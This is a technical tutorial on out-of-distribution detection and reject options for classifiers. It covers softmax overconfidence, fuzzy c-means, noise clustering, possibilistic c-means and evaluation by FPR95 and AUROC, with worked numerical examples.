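# Out-of-distribution detection in deployed classifiers using noise or outlier categories

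## Why a classifier needs an answer for inputs of no known class

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of known classes, which it learns from labelled examples. A standard classifier assigns one of these classes to every input, even an outlier, which is an input that belongs to none of them. For example, a model trained only on cats and dogs will label a fox as one or the other. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data, so that the classifier can decline to label an input when no known class fits.

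Outliers turn up in ordinary use. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, gives two examples from software that reads printed documents. Chinese has so many characters that a realistic training set misses some rare ones. And when the software splits a page into characters badly, the classifier receives fragments, or pieces of several characters run together. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, add broken sensors, inputs designed to mislead the model, and slow drift in the data. They name medical diagnosis and engineering as fields where a wrong prediction can have serious consequences.

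### Outputs that sum to one

Most neural classifiers end in a function called softmax. The network computes a score zᵢ for each class i, and softmax turns the scores into outputs:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, so people read them as probabilities. But they depend only on the differences between the scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged. Scores of 9 and 1, for example, give the same outputs as scores of −91 and −99. If uniformly low scores indicated that an input resembled no class, the softmax outputs would not show it.

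*Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) calls the result a closed-world assumption, in which the classifier must assign every input to a known class and cannot answer "none of the above". Training does not relax this assumption, because cross-entropy, the usual loss, pushes the output for the correct class towards 1 whether the example is close to the typical members of that class or far from all of them.

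Fuzzy c-means (FCM) has the same constraint in a form that is easier to follow by hand. FCM is a clustering method in which each class has a centre and each input has a membership in each class, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the input belongs to that class. To use FCM as a classifier, a builder can fix the centres at the class averages and compute memberships for new inputs. For each input, FCM minimises Σᵢ uᵢ^m dᵢ² over the memberships, where uᵢ is the input's membership in class i, dᵢ is its distance from centre i, and m > 1 is the fuzziness exponent, which sets how gradually membership changes with distance.

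Left to itself that sum is smallest when every membership is zero, as Keller and Krishnapuram, in *Possibilistic Clustering for Shape Recognition*, observe. FCM rules this out by requiring the memberships of each input to sum to one. Minimising under that condition makes uᵢ proportional to dᵢ^(−2/(m−1)), and the membership formula follows:

uᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ (dᵢ/dⱼ)^(2/(m−1))

The membership formula uses only the ratios of distances, so an input ten times as far from every class centre gets the same memberships. With a single known class, the formula returns 1 for any input. In *How to use the vegclust package*, a guide to software for classifying vegetation, De Cáceres and Wiser (2025) call the requirement that memberships sum to 1 the partition restriction, and note that it leaves no object unclassified.

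### A worked example

Suppose two classes on a line have centres at 0 and 4, and the inputs are at 1, 2 and 20. With m = 2, the exponent in the formula is 2. The input at 20 is 20 from the first centre and 16 from the second, so its membership in the first class is 1 / (1 + (20/16)²) = 0.39. The last column of the table shows softmax outputs for the same inputs, with the negative squared distance to each centre as the class score.

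| Input | Distance to 0 | Distance to 4 | FCM memberships | Softmax outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.9997 / 0.0003 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 20 | 20 | 16 | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.00 / 1.00 |

Both methods assign the input at 20 to the second class, although it is four times as far from that class's centre as the two centres are from each other. FCM gives it a membership of only 0.61 in that class. Softmax gives a value within 10⁻⁶² of 1, because it takes the exponential of the gap between the two scores, which is 144.

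Memberships alone cannot distinguish the input at 20 from one at about 2.22, just right of the midpoint. Both have distances in the ratio of 5 to 4, so both receive memberships of 0.39 and 0.61, and the modest 0.61 does not mark the input at 20 as an outlier. A smaller m makes the problem worse. At m = 1.1, the membership of the input at 20 in the second class rises to 0.99. Rehm, Klawonn and Kruse make the general point in *A Novel Approach to Noise Clustering for Outlier Detection* that even outliers can reach high memberships because the memberships sum to one.

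As an input moves very far away, the FCM ratios approach 1, so its memberships approach an even split. An input at 1,000 has memberships of 0.498 and 0.502. The softmax output for the second class, however, keeps approaching 1.

Softmax behaves this way beyond the toy example with two centres. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a version of this result for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When almost any input is scaled up by a growing factor, it eventually stays in one region. From then on, the scores change linearly with the factor, the gap between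 the highest score and the rest grows without limit, and the softmax output for one class tends to 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical linear parts in that region, a condition the authors think a normally trained network would hardly ever break.

Because of this theorem, these inputs are not revealed by a cut-off on the largest softmax output, or by temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the scores by a constant. The theorem assumes that inputs can lie arbitrarily far from the training data. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to images, and an image classifier's confidence on outliers has to be measured. Confidence far from the data also depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, give each of the K classes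 an output close to 1/K when an input is far from the data.

### Ambiguity and distance

The inputs at 2 and 20 are both poor candidates for a class name, because the one at 2 could belong to either class and the one at 20 probably belongs to neither.

Early work on rejection dealt with the first situation. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the rule that reaches a given error rate with the fewest rejections. As Dalitz states it, the rule rejects an input when the probability of every class falls below 1 − t, where the threshold t depends on how bad a rejection is relative to an error. But Chow assumed that all the classes and their probabilities were known beforehand, so the only reason to reject was doubt between known classes. Dubuisson and Masson, in a 1993 paper that Dalitz summarises, called this an ambiguity reject and added a distance reject,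 for an input so far from the training examples that it is unlikely to belong to any of their classes. They measured this distance as the average from the input to its k nearest training examples. Later authors often call distance rejection novelty rejection; *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines it as rejection in a region with little or no training data.

The running example shows that neither rule can replace the other. If we treat the FCM memberships as class probabilities and set t = 0.45, Chow's rule rejects any input whose largest membership is below 0.55. It therefore rejects the input at 2 and accepts the inputs at 1 and 20. A distance rule that rejects anything more than 4 from the nearest centre rejects the input at 20, which is 16 away, and accepts the other two. No threshold makes Chow's rule reject the input at 20 without also rejecting the one at 2, because their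 largest memberships are 0.61 and 0.50. With t = 0.45, Chow's rule does reject distant inputs to the right of about 42, where the memberships are close enough to equal that the largest falls below 0.55. Dalitz regards such rejections as a random side effect of a rule meant for another purpose. The example supports this view, since the rule accepts an outlier at 20 but rejects one at 50.

The two reasons also differ in what would remove them. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, as in a coin toss, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, as when someone does not know what a Swahili word means. More information can reduce only the epistemic kind. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) lists published warnings on this point,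 including one by van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020), who hold that a softmax output captures only aleatoric uncertainty reliably.

Ambiguity corresponds only roughly to chance, and distance to ignorance. More examples from the same two overlapping classes will not settle which class the input at 2 belongs to, while examples from around 20 would settle what lies there. But Hendrickx and colleagues also count as ambiguity the errors of a model too simple for its task, such as one that draws a straight boundary between classes that a curve separates. Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute those errors to lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also show that an overlap can vanish when someone measures a second feature in which the classes differ.

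### New classes and changed conditions

An OOD input comes from a different source than the training data, and it may or may not belong to a known class. The classifier should handle the input differently in each case.

New-class shift, also called semantic shift, brings inputs from classes absent in training. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The right response is to assign the input to no known class. Changed-conditions shift, or covariate shift, brings known classes under new conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. A pedestrian at night is still a pedestrian, so the best response is to label it as one if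 the model can still do so correctly. Formally, covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not the probability of each class given the input.

Distance from the training data does not correspond exactly to either kind. Tamang and colleagues point out that new-class shift can occur whether or not the distribution of inputs changes, since a fox may look much like a dog. In the running example, a member of a third class at 1 would score 0.90 for the first class at a distance of only 1, so both rejection rules would accept it. No threshold would fix this, so the builder needs other features that separate the new class from the known ones.

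Changed conditions can make a classifier reject an input of a known class or assign it to the wrong class. Suppose that a replacement sensor adds 5 to every reading. An input of the second class that used to read 4 now reads 9, and a rule with a limit of 4 rejects it. An input of the first class that used to read 0 now reads 5, close to the second class's centre, and FCM gives it a membership of 0.96 in the wrong class. The new sensor does not strictly fit the formal definition, because a reading of 5 no longer stands for the same class as before. But writers use the term more loosely. Hodge and colleagues include among its causes a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which also changes what a reading stands for.

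### What follows a rejection, and how to count the mistakes

A rejection is useful only if there is a sensible way to handle the rejected input. Most often, an expert decides the cases that the model rejects, and Hendrickx and colleagues note that this still saves time as long as those cases are few. A machine that has to act immediately needs a fallback instead. Hein and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could switch to redundant sensors where a diagnostic system would ask a doctor. The system can also delay the decision and request more data. This might be another measurement of the same object if the input is ambiguous, or labelled examples from the same region if the input is far from the training data. Hodge and colleagues recommend a plan, made before deployment, that sets out the immediate action for each alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the underlying problem.

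Every rejection rule accepts some outliers and rejects some inputs of known classes. Most research on outlier detection reports two figures for these errors. Both require the detector to give each input a score, such as its distance to the nearest centre, with higher scores for more outlying inputs.

Suppose a test set holds 20 known-class inputs and 10 outliers. Seven of the outliers score higher than all 20 known-class inputs. The other three each score higher than 18 of the known-class inputs and lower than the top two.

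FPR95 (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of outliers that a detector accepts as known when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class inputs. A "positive" is an input accepted as known, so a lower FPR95 is better. In this example, the threshold must accept 19 of the 20 known-class inputs, so it lies between the two highest-scoring ones. Three of the ten outliers score below it and are accepted as known, so FPR95 is 30%.

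AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random known-class input. The test set contains 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of one outlier and one known-class input. The outlier has the higher score in 7 × 20 + 3 × 18 = 194 of them, so AUROC is 194/200 = 0.97. A tie would count as half a pair. A detector that scores at random gets about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

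The same ten outliers thus give an AUROC of 0.97, which sounds nearly perfect, and an FPR95 of 30%, which would be alarming in many settings. The results differ because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while FPR95 is measured at a single threshold that someone might use.

### Three ways to add the missing answer

A builder can place a separate filter in front of an ordinary classifier or test its outputs. The three families of methods below instead include "none of these" in the classifier's own calculation.

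Noise clustering keeps the rule that an input's memberships sum to one but adds a noise cluster, which has no centre and is the same fixed distance from every input. An input much farther than that from all the real centres has most of its membership in the noise cluster. Possibilistic methods drop the rule and compute each class's membership from the distance to that class alone, so an input can have low membership in every class. *Soft Transition from Probabilistic to Possibilistic Fuzzy Clustering*, by Masulli and Rovetta, describes this as a change from relative to absolute membership. An outlier class is an extra output of a neural network, added to its K known classes, that the builder trains or computes to mean "none of these".

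In 2009, Dalitz argued that one cannot simply add "unknown" as class K + 1, because the training data contain nothing from which to estimate what unknown inputs look like. Some later methods supply examples of outliers during training, but their success depends on how well those examples represent the outliers the classifier will receive. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead constructs the extra class so that, in a ReLU network, it provably outweighs all the known classes far enough from the training data. This prevents the arbitrarily high confidence that Hein and colleagues found, but the guarantee covers only distant inputs, so it does not apply to a fox that looks like a dog.

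## Adding a noise cluster at a fixed distance from every class

Fuzzy c-means divides the whole membership of the input at 20 between the two known classes. *Characterization and detection of noise in clustering* (Davé, 1991) introduced a noise cluster to which noisy inputs can be assigned instead. *Robust fuzzy clustering algorithms* (Davé, 1993) defines this cluster's prototype as equidistant from all the points in the data set, at a distance δ called the noise distance.

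### Objective, memberships and updates

Cimino, Frosini and colleagues, in *On the Noise Distance in Robust Fuzzy C-Means*, write the quantity to minimise as

J = Σⱼ Σᵢ uᵢⱼ^m dᵢⱼ² + Σⱼ u\*ⱼ^m δ²

The first sum is the FCM objective over all inputs j, and u\*ⱼ is the membership of input j in the noise cluster. The second sum adds a penalty for noise membership that does not depend on where the input lies. For each input, the class memberships and the noise membership together sum to one.

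The minimisation runs as in FCM, with δ as one more distance, and gives, for a single input,

uᵢ = 1 / [(dᵢ/δ)^(2/(m−1)) + Σₖ (dᵢ/dₖ)^(2/(m−1))]

u\* = 1 / [1 + Σₖ (δ/dₖ)^(2/(m−1))]

When δ is very large, the term containing it in the first formula vanishes and the method reduces to FCM. When δ is very small, the noise cluster receives nearly all the membership.

In the running example, with centres at 0 and 4, m = 2 and δ = 3, the noise membership of the input at 20 is 1 / (1 + (3/20)² + (3/16)²) = 0.95. The table also includes the input at 2.22, which has almost the same FCM memberships as the input at 20.

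| Input | Class at 0 | Class at 4 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 2.22 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

The noise cluster reduces both class memberships by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same as under FCM. The memberships now also depend on absolute distance, so the inputs at 20 and 2.22 get different memberships.

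To find clusters in unlabelled data, the algorithm starts from a guess at the centres and alternates between two steps. It computes all the memberships from the current centres, and then moves each centre to a weighted average of the inputs:

vᵢ = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ^m xⱼ / Σⱼ uᵢⱼ^m

The noise cluster has no centre to update. The procedure stops when the memberships hardly change between iterations. As with FCM, it can converge to a poor solution, so users run it from several starting points.

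### Why outliers pull less on the centres

In the centre update, an input has weight u^m, where u is its membership in the class, and its pull on the centre is roughly that weight times its distance. Under FCM, the memberships of a very distant input approach 1/c, where c is the number of classes. Its weight therefore approaches (1/c)^m while its distance keeps growing, so a single bad input can move a centre arbitrarily far.

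With a noise cluster, the membership of a distant input in each class falls roughly as (δ/d)^(2/(m−1)). At m = 2, the input's weight falls as (δ/d)⁴ and its pull on the centre as δ⁴/d³, so more distant outliers move the centre less.

Suppose ten inputs lie exactly at 4 and the outlier lies at 20. The FCM weight of the outlier in the second class is 0.61², or 0.37, and one update moves the centre from 4 to 4.57. With the noise cluster, the weight is 0.0011 and the centre moves only to 4.002.

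De Cáceres and Wiser sort 41 wetland plots into three groups by the plant species recorded in each. The average distance between the three centres is 0.93 under k-means, which assigns each plot wholly to the nearest centre, and 0.92 under FCM. With a noise cluster at δ = 0.8, the average is 1.02, because atypical plots no longer pull the centres towards the middle.

Ben-David and Haghtalab (2014), in *Clustering in the Presence of Background Noise*, proved guarantees of this kind for the version with all-or-nothing memberships. In one case, two balls of radius r, with centres 10r apart, each hold half of the genuine data, and 5% of the data set is noise. The method minimises plain rather than squared distances. For any δ from 5r to 8.5r, it recovers the two groups exactly, and no genuine point ends up more than 4r farther from its centre than it would be without the noise.

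Ben-David and Haghtalab proved that using k-means with extra ordinary clusters instead can fail to collect the outliers. This can happen for any number of extra clusters smaller than the number of noise points, even when the genuine data form very tight groups. An ordinary cluster has a single center, and scattered outliers are not all close to any one point.

### From protecting centres to rejecting inputs

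Rehm and colleagues point out that noise clustering is meant mainly to limit how much outliers influence the clusters, and less to identify the outliers exactly. An outlier just inside δ may barely shift a cluster centre, but a classifier that assigns it to a class has still made an error. Well-placed centres are therefore weak evidence that the same δ rejects the right inputs.

A builder who already has labelled examples can skip the clustering, fix the centres at the class averages, and run the membership formula once for each new input. De Cáceres and Wiser demonstrate this with the wetland plots, treating 31 as two existing groups and the other ten as new. Assigning each new plot to its nearest centre puts all ten in a group, but with a noise distance of 0.8, six of them go to noise. The original groups came from k-means rather than botanists' labels, and nobody had independently marked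 which new plots were outliers, so the demonstration cannot give an error rate.

In De Cáceres and Wiser's analysis of all 41 plots, ten had their largest membership in the noise cluster. When they required a membership of at least 0.8 to assign a plot to any cluster, including noise, six plots still went to noise and six remained unassigned. They describe the unassigned plots as intermediates, but only one lay mainly between two vegetation groups, with memberships of 0.50 and 0.39. The other five were split mostly between one group and noise. A builder who wants to distinguish inputs that fall between classes from inputs that are far from every class should therefore look at which memberships are high, as well as whether any of them passes a cut-off.

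### The hard version

As m falls towards 1, the exponent 2/(m−1) grows without limit, and the smallest distance takes all the membership. If δ is smaller than every distance to a class centre, the noise cluster wins. The hard version is therefore a short rule:

- reject the input if every class centre is farther away than δ;
- otherwise assign it to the nearest centre.

The rule rejects any input farther than δ from every class. With δ = 3, it accepts the inputs at 1 and 2 and rejects the one at 20.

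The objective leads to the same rule. With all-or-nothing memberships, each input adds to the objective either its squared distance to the nearest centre or δ², whichever is smaller. Ben-David and Haghtalab proved that minimising this total is equivalent to ordinary clustering with every distance capped at δ. An input more than δ from every centre adds δ², and moving a centre slightly towards it doesn't change that amount, so the input exerts no pull on the centres.

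### What fuzziness and the number of classes change

Two common ways to turn fuzzy memberships into a decision can disagree. One, used by Cimino and colleagues, is to assign an input to the cluster in which it has the largest membership. An input's noise membership exceeds its membership in class i exactly when dᵢ is greater than δ, whatever the value of m, so this method always gives the same decision as the hard rule.

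The other way is to reject an input when its noise membership passes a fixed value such as one half. Suppose that all c classes are at the same distance d. Then

u\* = 1 / [1 + c (δ/d)^(2/(m−1))]

This exceeds one half when c (δ/d)^(2/(m−1)) is below 1, which means

d > δ · c^((m−1)/2)

The table gives the distance an input must exceed, in multiples of δ, before its noise membership passes one half.

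| Number of classes | m = 1.2 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 |

More classes therefore mean fewer rejections at the same δ. With 100 classes and m = 2, an input at a distance of 5δ from every class has a noise membership of 0.2 and a membership of 0.008 in each class, so the largest-membership rule rejects it but the one-half rule does not. The equal-distance case is also relevant to extreme outliers, because a very remote input is nearly the same distance from every centre.

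Where only one class centre is nearby, the one-half rule draws its boundary at a distance of about δ, as the hard rule does. Lowering the cut-off to 1/(c+1) would correct the equal-distance case but reject many good inputs near a single class. Rehm and colleagues also conclude that no constant cut-off on noise membership suits every partition, so they flag inputs whose noise membership is well above the data set's average. For a classifier that handles inputs one at a time, choosing the largest membership is simpler, and adding a class does not change the meaning of δ.

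### A constant distance before the softmax

A noise cluster can also be added to neural classifiers that compare distances. In few-shot learning, a classifier receives only a few labelled examples of each class. A common design, the prototypical network, uses an encoder to turn each image into a vector and averages the vectors of each class to get a centre. To classify a new image, it applies softmax to the negative distances from the image's vector to the centres.

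Kvinge, Howland and colleagues (2021), in *One Representation to Rule Them All*, append a constant M to the list of distances before the softmax and call the method Background Detection. The extra output is

p\* = exp(−M) / [exp(−M) + Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ)]

and the classifier rejects an image when p\* exceeds a threshold t. In the running example with M = 3, p\* is 0.11 for the input at 1, 0.16 for the input at 2, and 0.999998 for the input at 20. The number of classes matters here too. If all c distances are equal, p\* passes one half when d exceeds M + ln c, so going from 10 classes to 1,000 moves the boundary outwards by 4.6 units of distance.

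In their main tests, Kvinge and colleagues gave each classifier five labelled images of each of five classes, then 40 new images from those classes and 40 from other classes of the same data set. None of the test classes appeared in training. They repeated the test on 1,000 random selections of classes and images. The simplest competing method scores an image by its distance to the nearest class centre. Another, the learned boundary, uses a small extra network to score each pair of image and class centre.

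Their own preferred method replaces the constant with the distance to a "generic" point, placed either at the origin or at the average of the available images. An image closer to this point than to any class centre counts as an outlier. The table gives AUROC for all five methods, each with a ResNet18 encoder.

| Training data | Test data | Constant M | Nearest distance | Learned boundary | Point at origin | Point at average |
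|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | CIFAR100 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 0.847 | 0.902 | 0.884 |
| CUB-200 | CUB-200 | 0.880 | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.906 | 0.895 |
| Omniglot | Omniglot | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.926 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR100 | 0.775 | 0.801 | 0.763 | 0.743 | 0.806 |
| ImageNet | Omniglot | 0.586 | 0.855 | 0.685 | 0.746 | 0.821 |
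| ImageNet | Aircraft | 0.584 | 0.594 | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.618 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 0.718 | 0.727 | 0.653 | 0.752 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet | Fruits | 0.898 | 0.953 | 0.890 | 0.912 | 0.962 |

The constant scores below the plain nearest distance in all nine rows. Kvinge and colleagues ran fifteen more comparisons with two other encoders, and the constant scored higher in only two.

Once the network is trained, changing M raises or lowers p\* for every image but does not change their order, which depends only on the sum of exp(−dᵢ). AUROC depends only on that order, so the constant brings no advantage of its own. The differences in the table must therefore come from summing over all the classes instead of taking the nearest one, or from the effect of the constant during training. The tests do not separate these two causes.

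The same argument applies to noise clustering when the centres are fixed. The noise distance δ then does not affect how noise membership ranks the inputs, so choosing δ amounts to choosing a rejection threshold. A noise cluster is a convenient way for a classifier to answer "none of these", but it cannot improve how well a poor distance measure separates outliers.

The generic point does change the ranking, and it did best or tied for best in eight of the nine rows. However, it loses the constant's guarantee that an input extremely far from all the class centres will be rejected, because such an input may be just as far from the generic point.

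### Uniform noise in a Gaussian mixture

Statisticians have a close relative of the noise cluster. A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as draws from several normal distributions, here one per class, each with its own share of the data. Adding a component that spreads its probability evenly over a region of volume V gives outliers a source of their own. If π₀ is the share of noise, πᵢ the share of class i and Nᵢ(x) its normal density, the probability that an input x inside the region is noise is

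P(noise | x) = (π₀/V) / [π₀/V + Σᵢ πᵢ Nᵢ(x)]

Like u\* and p\*, this is a constant divided by the sum of that constant and class terms that shrink with distance. *Robust clustering methods* (Davé and Krishnapuram, 1997), a unified account of the field, includes the epsilon contamination model, in which a small share ε of the data comes from some other distribution. The uniform component is one choice for that distribution.

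Unlike noise clustering, the mixture requires the class shares to sum to 1 − π₀, so adding classes divides a fixed total among them. If an input has the same density under every class, its noise probability therefore does not depend on the number of classes.

In the mixture, the distance at which an input counts as noise also depends on the class's width. Suppose that noise makes up 5% of the data, spread evenly over an interval of length 100, and that two classes share the rest equally. If the other class is far away, an input is more likely than not to be noise when it is more than 3.45 from the centre of a class with a standard deviation of 1, or more than 6.48 from the centre of a class with a standard deviation of 2.

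In exchange, the builder has to estimate the widths and the share of noise, and choose the region. The region's size affects the limits only through its logarithm, so making the interval ten times as long moves the limit of the narrower class from 3.45 to 4.06. The region's edges matter more, because the uniform density is zero outside them and a literal implementation would assign the most extreme inputs to the known classes. A deployed classifier should use the constant π₀/V everywhere, although this no longer gives a proper probability model.

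If the mixture fits the data, P(noise | x) is a real probability, but a noise membership of 0.95 doesn't mean that x has a 95% chance of being noise. The membership depends on δ and m, and its formula has no term for how common outliers are.

### Classes of unequal width

Cimino and colleagues picture the noise distance as a sphere around every class centre, with the same radius δ whatever the size of the class. In their synthetic data, with three clusters of different sizes and ten outliers, shrinking δ eventually excludes members of the largest cluster. A radius wide enough for that cluster leaves empty space around the smaller ones, where outliers are accepted as members of a known class.

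One remedy is to rescale the distances. Rehm and colleagues mention the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from a class's centre relative to the spread of the class in that direction. If each class uses its own spread, δ = 3 means three standard deviations for every class.

Another remedy is to give each input its own δ. Davé and Sen do this in their generalised noise clustering (*Noise clustering algorithm revisited*, 1997), arguing that a single constant limits the method's scope. A builder could, for example, set δ based on the width of the class nearest to the input.

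Suppose the class at 4 in the running example is twice as wide as the class at 0, and the builder uses δ = 6 for inputs nearest to it and δ = 3 for the rest. The inputs at −4 and 8 are each 4 from the nearer centre and 8 from the other. With δ = 3 for both, each would have a noise membership of 0.59. With separate values, the noise membership stays at 0.59 for the input at −4 and drops to 0.26 for the input at 8, so only the input beside the narrower class is above one half.

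Davé and Sen also showed that the class membership in noise clustering is a product of two factors. One is the FCM membership, which divides the input among the classes. The other is a weight that falls as the input moves away from all of them. At m = 2 the weight works out as

w = 1 / [1 + H/(cδ²)]

where H is the harmonic mean of the squared distances to the c centres. Small distances dominate a harmonic mean, so an input close to any one class keeps most of its weight. The weight behaves like a possibilistic membership, the subject of the next section.

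Davé and Sen (1998), in *Generalized noise clustering as a robust fuzzy c-M-estimators model*, later replaced this weight with others from robust statistics, where M-estimators find the centre of a sample while limiting the influence of extreme values. One of their examples, Tukey's biweight, is zero beyond a set distance, so a remote outlier doesn't affect the centre. These weights still need a scale. Allowing many values of δ removes the restriction to equal spheres, but the builder then has to justify more values, and rules for choosing even one δ need care.

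### A distance that means something

All of these methods assume that outliers lie farther from the class centres than known inputs do. Whether they do depends on the features and on how the builder measures distance between them. In the table above, the Omniglot rows give results for handwritten characters. The constant reached an AUROC of 0.989 when the encoder had trained on other Omniglot characters. With an encoder trained on ImageNet photographs, its AUROC fell to 0.586, not far above chance, and the AUROC for the nearest distance fell from 0.995 to 0.855. The characters were equally different from one another in both tests, but the second encoder had not learned to place them at useful distances.

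Hand-chosen features need the same care. De Cáceres and Wiser consider the ordinary distance between raw species counts unsuitable for comparing vegetation. They divide each plot's record by its length as a vector, so that the distance reflects the mix of species rather than the total amount of plants. On this scale, two plots with no species in common are √2, or about 1.41, apart, and a noise distance of 0.8 can be compared with that value. They warn that a different definition of resemblance can lead to completely different groups.

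New inputs may also have features that the training data lacked. When a new plot contains an unfamiliar species, their software adds it to the old records with a value of zero. Dropping the species instead would exclude some of the best evidence that the plot is unusual from the distance calculation.

The distance need not be Euclidean. *Robust fuzzy clustering of relational data* (2002) applies a noise class to tables of pairwise dissimilarities, including ones that could not be distances between points in Euclidean space. *Robust fuzzy clustering for high-dimensional multivariate time series with outlier detection* (2025) uses reconstruction error. Each cluster has a simplified description of its typical series, and a new series is far from a cluster if that description reproduces it badly. A series whose reconstruction error exceeds δ for every cluster belongs mostly to the noise cluster.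 The same formulas work with these measures, but a value of δ chosen for one measure is meaningless for another.

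## Giving each class its own independent membership

With a noise cluster, the memberships of each input still sum to one, so a high membership in one class leaves less for the others. Krishnapuram and Keller (1993) introduced possibilistic c-means (PCM), which drops this condition and computes an input's membership in each class from its distance to that class alone. They interpret this membership as how possible it is that the input belongs to the class.

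### The objective and its penalty

Without the sum-to-one condition, the FCM objective is smallest when every membership is zero, so PCM needs a penalty for low membership. Xenaki, Koutroumbas and Rontogiannis (2014), in *A Novel Adaptive Possibilistic Clustering Algorithm*, give the 1993 objective as

J = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ^m dᵢⱼ² + Σᵢ ηᵢ Σⱼ (1 − uᵢⱼ)^m

where ηᵢ is the class scale and the other symbols are those of the noise-clustering objective. A membership of 1 adds dᵢⱼ² to the total and a membership of 0 adds ηᵢ. High membership is therefore cheaper near the centre, and low membership is cheaper far from it.

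No term contains more than one membership, so each can be minimised separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives u^(m−1) d² = η (1 − u)^(m−1), and solving for u gives

u = 1 / (1 + (d²/η)^(1/(m−1)))

The membership u is 1 at the centre and 0.5 at d² = η, whatever the value of the fuzziness exponent m. The exponent sets how fast u changes around that point. At twice the distance where u is 0.5, u is 0.20 with m = 2 and 0.06 with m = 1.5.

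In 1996 Krishnapuram and Keller published a second version, with the penalty γ(u ln u − u) and no fuzziness exponent. The resulting membership, u = exp(−d²/γ), falls much faster at large distances than in the first version. It is 0.37 at d² = γ, and the class scale η, the squared distance at half membership, is 0.69γ. Copying a scale from one formula to the other without this correction changes which inputs the classifier rejects.

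### Outliers and ambiguous inputs

The table gives the memberships in the running example, with centres at 0 and 4, m = 2 and η = 9 for both classes.

| Input | Class at 0 | Class at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2.22 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

An outlier has low membership in every class, while an ambiguous input has similar, high memberships in at least two. A builder can test for them separately, which was impossible with the FCM memberships. The first test rejects an input as an outlier if its largest membership is below 0.5, which removes only the input at 20. The second sends a remaining input to an expert as ambiguous if its two largest memberships differ by less than 0.1, which selects the inputs at 2 and 2.22. The outlier test has to come first because the input at 20 also meets the condition for ambiguity.

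An input can have high membership in two classes without being ambiguous. The input at 1 has a membership of 0.50 in the class at 4 only because the half-membership distance is 3 and the centres are 4 apart. Every input from 1 to 3 has a membership of at least 0.50 in both classes.

When all classes share one scale, the largest membership falls below one half exactly when the nearest centre is more than √η away, which is the hard noise rule with δ = √η. The largest membership ranks inputs in the same order as the nearest distance, so the two scores have the same AUROC for any m. PCM can rank outliers differently from the nearest distance only if the classes have different scales.

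Adding a class is simpler in PCM than in noise clustering, because the existing memberships stay the same. The new class still adds a region where the classifier accepts inputs, and some outliers will fall inside it.

### One noise cluster for each class

De Cáceres and Wiser state, citing *Robust clustering methods*, that one run of PCM amounts to c independent runs of noise clustering, each with a single cluster and δ² = η.

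In a noise-clustering run with one class, input j has membership uⱼ in the class and 1 − uⱼ in the noise cluster, so the run minimises Σⱼ uⱼ^m dⱼ² + Σⱼ (1 − uⱼ)^m δ². This is the PCM objective for one class, with δ² in place of η. Adding the objectives of the c runs gives the full PCM objective. The runs share no memberships or centres, so minimising the total is the same as minimising each run's objective separately.

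In the running example, when both classes share one noise cluster, the input at 2 has a membership of 0.41 in each class and 0.18 in noise. Running each class separately, with the same δ = 3, gives it 0.69 in the class and 0.31 in noise, because the classes no longer compete for it.

In Davé and Sen's two-factor form, the FCM factor is always 1 when there is only one class. Only the possibilistic factor remains, and it moves each centre towards a dense region of the data, an effect they call mode seeking.

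### Why learned centres can coincide

When PCM learns the centres from unlabelled data, it moves each one to an average of all the inputs, weighted by their memberships in that class. This step does not depend on the other centres, so, as Xenaki and colleagues explain, two centres that start near the same dense region will both move to its middle. FCM avoids this because an input with high membership in one class must have low membership in the others.

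Centres merge more easily when the scale η is larger. Suppose ten inputs lie at 0 and ten at 4, with m = 2 and one centre starting at each group. With η = 9, each centre moves towards the other group, and they settle at about 0.8 and 3.2. With η = 16, both move to 2, where there are no inputs.

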